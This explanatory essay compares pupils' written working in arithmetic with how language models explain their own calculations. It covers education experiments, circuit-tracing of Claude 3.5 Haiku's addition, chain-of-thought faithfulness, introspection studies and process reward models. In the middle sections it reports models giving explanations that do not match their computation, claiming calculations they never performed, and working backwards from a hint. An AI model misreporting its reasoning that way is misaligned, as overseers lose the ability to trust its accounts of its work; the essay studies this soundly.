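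The two studies disagree about who benefits. Hickendorff and colleagues found a similar improvement among weak and strong pupils. In Fagginger Auer's study, only pupils below the median improved. Their accuracy was 40% on problems they had chosen to solve mentally and 50% on matching problems where they had to write. Abler pupils went from 73% to 69%, which was not a reliable change, and took 21 seconds longer when they had to write. The difference between the two ability groups was only borderline significant, so the evidence that weaker pupils gain is stronger than the evidence that abler pupils don't.

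Written work can also give a misleading impression of the methods pupils know. A quick way to solve 2475 ÷ 25 is to work out 2500 ÷ 25 and subtract 1. Pupils interviewed by Hickendorff and colleagues used this shortcut in 95% of their mental solutions but in only 13% of written ones. Pupils who noticed the shortcut probably had little need for paper. A teacher who looked only at written solutions would have concluded that hardly anyone had noticed it.

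### Teaching pupils to write, or telling them when they are wrong

A rule can make pupils write out their working during a test without changing what they do when writing is optional. In *Training Can Increase Students’ Choices for Written Solution Strategies and Performance*, Fagginger Auer, Hickendorff and van Putten (2018) tried to produce a more lasting change by giving 147 sixth graders of below-average mathematical ability three individual 15-minute training sessions.

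Half of the pupils had to write their calculations so that another child could see how they solved the problem. If their first answer was wrong, the experimenter helped them through a step-by-step plan for written division. The other pupils could work however they liked. The experimenter told them only whether their answer was right and, if it was wrong, had them try once more.

Both groups improved by about the same amount. Before training, pupils in the group that had to write showed no written working on 35% of the division problems, and those in the practice group showed none on 30%. Afterwards, when everyone could choose again, these shares fell to 13% and 17%. Across both groups, the estimated chance that an average pupil would solve an average problem rose from 24% to 48%.

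The practice group had started to write without instruction. They wrote their calculations on 81% of problems in the first session and 93% in the third. Pupils had to redo a problem if they got it wrong, and answers with written working were right more often, so feedback on answers alone gave them a reason to write. The practice group also moved towards the standard written method as much as the other group did.

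An important limit of this result is that the pupils had already learned written division at school. Feedback could encourage them to use a method they knew, but it would do less for a pupil who had never learned one. The pupils may also have written more because they guessed that the adult sitting beside them wanted to see working. In the first training session, before feedback could have had much effect, they wrote on more problems than they had in the classroom a week earlier.

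The step-by-step plan may also have helped more than the results suggest, because pupils in the practice group solved about one more problem per session, which could have made up for the lack of a plan. The study had no untrained group of similar ability and no follow-up test months later. But above-average pupils in the same classes, who had no training, improved less over the same period, which makes it more likely that the training itself helped.

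In a questionnaire, 49% of the pupils said they left out working because they did not feel it was necessary, and 41% because it was faster. Only 11% said it was smarter to solve a problem mentally. Pupils who leave out working for speed might change their minds after a few wrong answers, as the practice group seems to have done.

### Asking pupils to explain why

The Dutch pupils had to write what they did, but not why it worked. Psychologists use the term self-explanation for explanations that learners produce to make sense of new material for themselves. A child can write "736 − 640 = 96" without explaining why 20 lots of 32 can be subtracted at once, which would require connecting the step to the meaning of division.

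Simply reporting a strategy typically has little effect on learning, as Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts, and researchers do not count it as self-explanation. Evidence that explaining helps learning therefore does not necessarily show that written working does.

In *Promoting Transfer*, Rittle-Johnson (2006) studied 85 children in third to fifth grade who were learning to solve equivalence problems. Some children learned a correct procedure from an adult, while others had to invent one. Within each group, some children also had to explain why a correct answer was right and a common wrong answer was wrong. The children who explained did better than those who didn't at solving problems and at adapting what they had learned to new types of problem, and they still had this advantage two weeks later. They did no better on a separate test of their understanding of equivalence. Their explanations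 usually described a procedure and rarely gave a reason for it.

Explaining solutions seems to help children less when someone has already taught them the idea. Matthews and Rittle-Johnson (2009) first taught 48 children what equivalence means, then asked some of them to explain solutions as they practised. Explaining had no effect on what the children learned.

Explaining also takes time that children could spend on more problems. In *Is self-explanation worth the time?*, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) found that children who explained learned more than children who solved the same number of problems without explaining. Their advantage was smaller, and appeared on only some measures, over children who used the extra time to solve more problems.

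A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, gives a broader picture of self-explanation in mathematics. It compared learners who had to explain with learners who did not, and measured the differences in standard deviations:

| What the test measured | Tested the same day | Tested a week to a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Solving familiar types of problem | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Understanding concepts | 0.33 | −0.05 |
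| Adapting a method to new types of problem | 0.46 | 0.32 |

An effect of 0.28 would move an average learner from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. These gains are worthwhile for a few added questions, but only the improvement in adapting methods clearly lasted, and just nine experiments included a later test. The meta-analysis may also overstate the effects because it covered only published studies.

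There is even less evidence from ordinary classrooms. Seven experiments took place in classrooms, but none studied primary or secondary classes working without computers. Their average effect on solving familiar problems was 0.38 (p = .08), and the effect on understanding was smaller and less certain.

Learners gained more understanding when they had help with their explanations, through training in how to explain, partial explanations to fill in, or a list to choose from. The benefits were not reliably smaller in experiments that gave both groups equal time, so extra study time probably doesn't account for them.

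The benefit of explaining also depends on what children explain. In a 1995 experiment by Siegler, five-year-olds who explained correct solutions learned much more than those who explained their own answers, which were often wrong. The second group did no better than children who explained nothing. This is a problem for using self-explanation research to support showing working, because pupils normally write out their own solutions before the teacher has said whether those solutions are right.

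Research on other school subjects and materials suggests similar limits. A larger meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, summarized in Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), found that self-explanation had an average effect of 0.48 when learners solved problems and 0.79 when they studied a text. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* found that pupils benefited less from studying worked solutions when they also had to explain them.

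I think these experiments show that asking children for explanations can change what they learn. They give much weaker support to a general rule that pupils should write out every step, especially if they already understand the method or are explaining a wrong answer.

### Children who calculate well without writing

Some children have a good method but don't write it down. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience.

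Researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities of two goods from each working child. They might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The child had to work out both prices, add them to get 37 rupees, and give change from a 200-rupee note. The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the child arithmetic problems in the format used at school.

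For comparison, schoolchildren in Delhi sold goods in a pretend market, where they could use pen and paper and take as long as they liked. The first two rows of the table come from this study, and the last comes from a later one in Delhi:

| Task | Children who worked in markets | Schoolchildren with no selling experience |
|---|---|---|
| Market sales, correct by the second try | 96–99% | 51–69% |
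| School-format division | 15% | 56% |
| Market word problem without paper, correct on the first try | 36% | 1% |

None of the working children in the first Delhi study wrote anything during the sales. Many children in the later study said they broke calculations into easier parts, such as treating 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus 43. A teacher who saw only their attempts at school-format division would have badly underestimated their arithmetic.

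The working children did badly on abstract division problems even when the researchers read them aloud, so writing itself was not the main obstacle. In the first Delhi study, only 11% of them solved one. Their use of pen and paper rose as problems became less familiar, from 4% for an item they sold to 58% for problems with no concrete setting. Banerjee and colleagues think the school format led the children to try taught procedures they had not mastered.

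The schoolchildren, by contrast, wrote a great deal, averaging 102 numbers and 22 operations each, and nearly half of them repeated an operation they had already written. Some solved 24 × 8 by adding eight 24s, and 17% used tally marks or similar counting methods extensively. Many of their answers were right, but their methods were too slow for a market. In the later study, when the pretend market had a time limit and no paper, only 10% of the schoolchildren could give the correct change.

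In this case the children's written work was more informative than their answers, because it showed how inefficient their methods were. It may have shown this partly because the children were calculating on paper and would gain no marks for a particular layout. If they had expected marks for standard multiplication, some might have tallied on their fingers and written only the expected lines.

The working children had also completed about one grade less of school on average, and nobody had assigned children at random to work in markets, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from selling experience. It also didn't test what happens when pupils have to write. It does show that a blank page is weak evidence that a child can't calculate, and that extensive written working doesn't reliably indicate an efficient method.

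### Marks for working

Teachers may reward working even when it is wrong. An article in Tes, an education magazine, describes an exercise in which teachers ranked pupils' solutions. They tended to give high ranks to solutions with some working, especially if it included a picture, even when the reasoning was inaccurate. They gave low ranks to correct answers that had no working. A pupil who noticed this would have a reason to write plausible working for an answer, however they had reached it.

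An experiment on whether marks for written working change how children calculate, or only what they write down, would have to give two groups the same teaching and instructions but award marks for working in only one group. A brief search found no such study. In Kirk and Ashcraft's experiments, hints about the wanted strategy changed what adults reported, but those adults were not being marked.

The closest test of requiring written working is a small experiment in a Maine high school, reported in *The Benefits of Using Pencil and Paper in Math* (Hinkley, Heffernan and Bouygues, 2020). It compared 12 students who did their online homework as usual with 15 who could earn half of their homework credit by handing in their written work. The second group's scores improved by about 13 points more than the first group's between a test before the homework and one after it. With so few students, a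 difference at least this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time even if offering credit for written work had no effect.

The students who could earn credit for their written work also watched a video about the importance of pencil and paper, so even a clear result would not have separated the effect of the credit from that of the video. Hinkley and colleagues acknowledge that handing in work for credit could have affected the results. They also did not know how the other students solved their problems, and some of those students may have used paper too.

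The Dutch rule about empty boxes also tied marks to writing, and any scribble could have satisfied it. Most of the pupils who had previously calculated in their heads still wrote a recognizable division method, and only 5% to 14% of them, depending on the problem, wrote something wrong or unclear. But their teacher had also told them to write down their calculations, and they might have done so even if their marks hadn't depended on it.

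## A language model that adds one way and explains another

When a pupil writes that they "carried the 1", a teacher has only the page, the time taken and the pupil's behaviour to judge whether they did. A language model is a computer program, so a researcher can get more direct evidence. They can record the model's internal activity while it produces an answer, change part of that activity and see whether the answer changes.

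In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens to make 9. The internal activity that produced the 95 looked quite different from the method it described.

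### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues describe that activity in terms of features, which are patterns that respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. They found that Haiku works on the size of the sum and on its last digit at the same time.

The first route is approximate. A feature that responds to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates another that represents a sum near 92. The second route is exact but deals only with last digits. A feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 in the ones place activates one for sums ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

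Haiku's explanation was therefore partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. It seems to have memorized that sum, as many people have. But in the routes they traced, the researchers found no step where the model carries a 1 or adds 3, 5 and 1. The tens digit comes from the estimate of size, which the explanation did not mention.

The researchers first traced the sum on its own. They then traced the 95 in the conversation where Haiku gave its explanation and found the same features, so the mismatch doesn't come from Haiku adding differently in that conversation.

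### How circuit tracing finds the routes

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. So Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that imitates the original's neurons using 30 million features. Only a few of these features are active at once. To find out what a feature does during addition, they ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted the ones that activated it.

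They then worked backwards from the answer, 95, identifying the features that had contributed to it, the features that had contributed to those, and so on back to the question. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, is usually so complicated that they remove the weaker connections and group related features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppressed features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the last-digit route failed but the size route stayed mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit route. The exact wrong answers were less predictable. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, rather than a number ending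 in 2, as 6 + 6 does.

A better test came from text that contains no sum. Haiku uses the same 6-and-9 feature to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

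The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, though these determine how information moves from one word to another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needs hours to understand what it captures, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

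The interventions are good evidence that Haiku uses the two routes, but the evidence that it does not also carry is weaker. The method missed part of the computation, and a carrying step could be there.

### Adding by turning around circles

Other researchers have studied addition by asking how a model represents a single number. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

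They found that a model's internal activity for a number *a* fits a combination of a straight line and four circles. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, meaning that the position on each circle repeats whenever *a* increases by that circle's period. On a circle of period *T*, *a* has coordinates cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*). A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix.

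To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the angles work out as follows:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, if the angle is exact |

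The largest circle would be enough only if the model were perfectly precise, because neighbouring numbers on it are 3.6° apart and a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the smallest circle, neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides. The large circle can therefore give the approximate size while the small ones determine the last digit, much like Haiku's two routes.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this structure by running it on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserting their helix for the right one. At best, the helix raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted all the original activity for the right number. A polynomial, which has no circular part, raised the score by only 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it is probably not the only way these models represent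 numbers.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B also uses its addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The researchers tested this by moving the model's internal activity from one question to another. When they inserted the activity from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted activity from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model never answered with a month, and more than 60% of the time it gave the predicted number or that number plus 100.

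Much of the model's addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

Goodfire, the company behind the research, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. Goodfire acknowledges in the summary that the team had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to control the answer.

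A model writes the leftmost digits of its answer first, so it needs to know what to carry before it has written the digits to their right. This problem is easier to see in longer sums than in 36 + 59. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied it in Qwen3-4B using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

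In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. Together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, so the carry is 1. When this amount is close to a whole number, a small error in estimating it can change the carry and make the digit wrong by one. The model's errors were concentrated in such cases.

"Carried the 1" would therefore describe how Qwen adds long numbers somewhat better than it describes how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Unlike a pupil, though, Qwen does not finish the ones column before moving left.

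### Why the model describes carrying

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because Haiku learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which were written by people and usually describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its internal connections to make its predictions more accurate. In the citation to *Polymer*, for example, predicting 1995 requires addition, but the text shows no working that the model could imitate.

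On this account, nothing in training pushed Haiku's explanation to match its calculation. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people also explain themselves by giving a plausible cause. But the children who misreported the inversion shortcut described adding and subtracting, which they had been doing a few problems earlier, while Haiku described a method that it may have used only when writing out the steps.

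The account is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. One test would be to train two copies of a model on the same sums but different explanations, one set describing carrying and the other rounding. If the copies then explained 36 + 59 differently but added the numbers by the same routes, the explanations would probably have come from the training text.

It's also unclear how the model produced its explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that a model explains an answer through a separate computation, which may reconstruct a plausible story from the answer alone. But that computation could also use the real cause without mentioning it, and readers can't tell from a transcript which happened. Lindsey and colleagues report tracing the computation that led to "95", but not the one that led to "carried the 1". The explanation might have drawn on the model's real last-digit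 computation and added the schoolbook steps around it.

### Working that comes before the answer

Haiku gave its explanation after it had answered, so the explanation couldn't have helped it add. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, can help. Once the model has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", that text becomes part of its input, and the model can use it to work out the next digit. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer.

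Anthropic gives examples of both faithful and unfaithful reasoning. When Claude solved a problem that required the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included an intermediate step, finding the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps leading to that answer.

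Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested written addition more systematically, using three checkpoints (saved copies from successive stages of training) of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3. The first was trained on example answers, the second also on preferences between answers, and the third also with rewards for answers that a program could check.

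The checkpoints solved sums with two, four or six digits, with and without written working. Only the last checkpoint did significantly better with working, by 6.2 percentage points, but its gain was not significantly larger than the first checkpoint's. The comparison also leaves out problems that a checkpoint failed to finish, which happened more often with the last checkpoint.

Dalton then gave each checkpoint the working that the others had written. All three were more accurate with working from the last checkpoint, so they were using what it had written. Part of the benefit may have come from copying, because the working for a sum often contains most or all of the answer.

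Another experiment blocked the model from attending to particular lines of its own working. Blocking lines that applied a carry changed the model's later predictions more in the last two checkpoints than in the first. Blocking lines that repeated the problem or only formatted the page had little effect at any checkpoint. The experiment measured how much the predictions changed, not whether they became less accurate, but it is evidence that the model was using what it had written about carrying.

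Dalton also detected the carry in the model's internal activity using probes, small classifiers that read information from that activity. But replacing the relevant activity with activity from a sum with a different carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. A second method succeeded in 1.6% of cases in the first checkpoint and 12.5% in the last. The model may store the carry in a form that these methods can't alter cleanly, or the probes may have found information that the model doesn't use.

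### Training models to explain themselves

If models describe the schoolbook method because they learned from human explanations, better training examples might make their explanations more accurate. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran experiments on a model to find out what affected its answers, then used the results as training examples.

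In one task, the model had to predict what would happen to its answer if researchers replaced part of its internal activity. In another, it saw a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A" and had to predict what it would answer without the hint. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to make these predictions about itself and trained Llama 3.1 8B to make them about Qwen. The table shows how often each prediction was entirely correct:

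| Model making the predictions about Qwen | Replacing internal activity | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama, after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen, without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The researchers chose questions so that the hint made a difference in about half of cases, but before training, Qwen predicted a difference in only 8.6%. Training helped a great deal, and it helped Qwen more than Llama. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has "privileged access" to its own workings.

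A third task suggests that this access depends on how similar the two models are. Models had to describe what a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B responds to, and another model scored their descriptions out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features, while the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and Qwen scored 70.3. A model may therefore only need to work much like the one it describes. The training had changed even the "self-explaining" models, so they were describing earlier copies of themselves.

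*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports encouraging evidence that a model's explanations can keep up with changes in its behaviour. The models in the study trained on a fixed set of explanations while their behaviour drifted, yet their explanations came to fit their new behaviour better than the behaviour the training examples described.

None of these tasks required an account like "I estimated the size and worked out the last digit separately". A model can correctly predict that removing a hint will change its answer without describing the steps in between. To train Haiku to describe how it adds, researchers would first need reliable descriptions of the routes it uses, which are slow to produce. They might not need many, since Llama 3.1 8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores for describing features with only 0.8% of the training features. Li and colleagues still say that people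 should check such explanations by experiment when the stakes are high.

### Noticing an internal state

Some models can report a change in their internal activity without special training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

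Under the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In the capital-letters example, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred that state by reading its own output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, because otherwise an injected concept of love might just make it write the word "love". Haiku's account of carrying fails the first condition. When a model succeeds in the injection experiments, this is good evidence that it meets the first three conditions, but only indirect evidence that it meets the fourth.

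Later studies suggest that noticing a change and identifying it are separate abilities. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of introspection in several openly available models, but also describes work in which models could not reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a matched change to their input. Those models may have noticed only that something was unusual. Training can improve both abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which trained models detected up to 95.5% of changes and correctly named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms.

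Zou, Sun and colleagues made the task easier to score in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026). They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". A random guess among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
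| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

The first column overstates how well the models do, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Performance also depended on how the researchers labelled the positions. When they numbered them in a random order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

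The experiment's main strength is that it shows how the models produce their reports. Zou and colleagues found one group of components that affects whether a model reports a change and another that helps select which position it reports. When they redirected the second group to a different position, the models tended to report that position. These reports depended on the internal state they described, and nobody has shown that this is true of Haiku's explanation.

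Reporting that something changed at position 6 is still much simpler than explaining how 36 + 59 became 95. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a related point about a method that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. Training rewards a sentence if a second model can reconstruct the activity from it, so the sentence may identify the right state and still be wrong about what that state does. "The model is adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1" might score well because it mentions the right numbers, even if the model isn't carrying anything.

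To test whether a model can explain a procedure, researchers would have to change the procedure and see whether the explanation changes with it. For example, they could suppress Haiku's last-digit route and ask again how it got its answer. If it still described adding the ones and carrying the 1, its explanation would not depend on how it had added.

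## Rewarding correct steps in model training

A teacher would give full marks to Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1, because the arithmetic in the explanation is correct, even though the model seems to have added the numbers in a different way.

AI developers automate the marking of shown work with process reward models, which score each written step of a solution. A model rewarded only for right answers will reach some of them through bad steps, and training then makes those steps more likely. Scoring the steps should prevent this, but a step that looks correct can score highly even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer.

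### How a process reward model scores a solution

Given a question and a complete solution, an outcome reward model estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model scores each step separately. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the score for step *t* is *p*ₜ = PRM([*q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁], *x*ₜ), where *q* is the question, *x*ₜ is the step and the other *x*s are the steps before it.

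To build a process reward model, developers collect solutions and label each step as correct or incorrect. They train a language model to predict the labels, then choose a rule for combining its step scores into one score for the whole solution.

Suppose the problem is to share three boxes of 12 pencils among four children after throwing away 8 broken ones. A model writes two solutions, and the process reward model gives each step the (invented) score in brackets:

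| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 3 × 12 = 36 (0.95) | 36 − 8 = 28 (0.90) | 28 ÷ 4 = 7 (0.90) | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Solution B | 3 × 12 = 36 (0.95) | 36 − 8 = 26 (0.20) | 26 ÷ 4 = 6.5 (0.60) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

All three rules rank solution A first. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps were, the product of the scores is the probability that the solution has no mistakes. The same scores can also help locate a mistake, since the probability that solution B first goes wrong at step 2 is 0.95 × (1 − 0.20), or 0.76.

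The product favours short solutions. If a model wrote solution A in six steps that each scored 0.90, the product would fall to 0.53, while the lowest score would stay at 0.90. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that the last score worked slightly better than the product for choosing between solutions.

The labelling rules matter in step 3 of solution B, where the division is correct but uses the wrong number. Some researchers would label the step correct, while others would label it incorrect because they count every step after the first mistake as incorrect.

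### Word problems and competition problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw each problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. After removing unreliable annotations, the researchers had 9,856 labelled steps from 1,560 solutions.

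Researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with right answers, how often at least one step was wrong. In one example, a model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

For each problem the model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model:

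| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
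| Imitation, then rewards from the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained only on right answers got almost as many answers right as models trained to imitate human solutions, but they wrote more wrong steps.

The outcome reward model was trained only on labels for final answers, yet its scores agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that correct steps were easier for the model to recognize than correct answers. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

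The last three rows are too close to rank because the researchers checked the steps of only 200 solutions per model, and the annotators often disagreed. The 3.5% figure would fall to 0.5% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and rise to 6.5% if one was enough.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI got a clearer result with harder problems and about eighty times as many labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), they collected 800,000 human labels for steps in GPT-4's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The model trained with process supervision solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems, significantly more than with outcome supervision. Either the harder problems or the extra labels could explain why step labels improved final answers more than they had on GSM8K.

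Only 11.2% of the 1,152 steps that *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) sampled from these data contained errors, so a scorer that approved every step would be right 89% of the time. In a harder test, ProcessBench, scorers must therefore find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. The test's F1 score, out of 100, is a type of average of a scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, and it is low if either accuracy is low.

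### Choosing a solution and training the model that writes it

The 78% came from choosing among solutions that a model had already written. This can produce better answers without changing the model, just as a teacher can pick the best of a pupil's 96 attempts without the pupil learning anything.

Uesato and colleagues also used step scores for training. They had the model propose 96 versions of each step, kept the version with the highest score and continued from there. They then trained the model on the finished solutions. When the trained model wrote one solution per problem without a reward model, it got 34.4% of the answers wrong, down from 41.1%. Rewarding only right answers lowered the error rate to 35.0%, so the step scores added very little in this test.

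When researchers use a scorer only to choose among a model's solutions, the scorer's flaws matter if the model happens to write a bad solution that scores well. Training on the scores makes the model write more high-scoring solutions, including bad ones.

Choosing among solutions helps weak models most. Gadetsky and colleagues gave a small Llama model three sets of mathematics problems. It averaged 14.6% with one attempt at each problem, and 31.7% with 256 attempts and a process reward model to guide the search. With larger models, the guided search gained less over taking the model's most common answer.

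### Labels without human graders

Few groups can afford 800,000 human labels, so many generate labels automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of those attempts that reach the right answer. If 15 of 16 attempts from "36 − 8 = 28" reach the correct answer, 7, that step scores 0.94. The incorrect step "36 − 8 = 26" scores 0.13 if the model recovers and reaches 7 in 2 of 16 attempts.

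This measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, which isn't the same as whether the step is correct, because a strong model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a right one. The formal definition in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) has a similar problem. It counts a step as correct if at least one solution with the right answer contains it, so even the false statement "there are 2 days in a day" counted as correct.

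Automatic labels seem to make scorers much worse at finding mistakes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists ProcessBench results for two scorers built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained on Lightman's human labels scored 56.5, and the one trained on automatic labels scored 28.9. But when Gadetsky and colleagues used a similar pair of scorers to choose the best of eight solutions, both averaged 60.4% correct. A scorer can apparently tell good solutions from bad ones without being able to locate the mistakes in the bad ones.

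Other researchers take labels from programs that check logic. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, to label steps, then trains a scorer that reads only ordinary language. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start with a chain of logical steps that a program has verified, change one step so that it no longer follows from those before it, and recompute everything after it. The scorer then learns from pairs of solutions that are identical up to a known first error.

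When Chi and Wang used their scorers to choose the best of eight solutions to logic problems, the average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 for a Llama model and from 0.567 to 0.615 for a Qwen model. These results were only slightly better than those of the best competing scorers, which reached 0.575 and 0.610. The training transferred only weakly to mathematics, where the Llama scorer's result on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 19.2.

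For their counterfactuals, Chi and Wang change a step in a text and use logic to work out what should follow. They do not test whether a model that had written the step would have changed its answer.

### Learning to check steps from answers alone

Fan and colleagues trained a model to grade steps without giving it any step labels. The model reads somebody else's solution, writes out its checks, labels every step and predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward only if its prediction about the final answer is correct. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training, and o1-mini, an older reasoning model, scored 87.9.

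The idea is that checking steps carefully leads to better predictions about answers, so rewarding the predictions also encourages the checking. Writing out the checks was essential. Training improved a related model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it could write them out, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give its labels without them.

Fan and colleagues support the idea with an inequality:

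I(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ H(*D* | *R*) − H_b(*P*ₑ) − H(*D* | *Y*, *R*)

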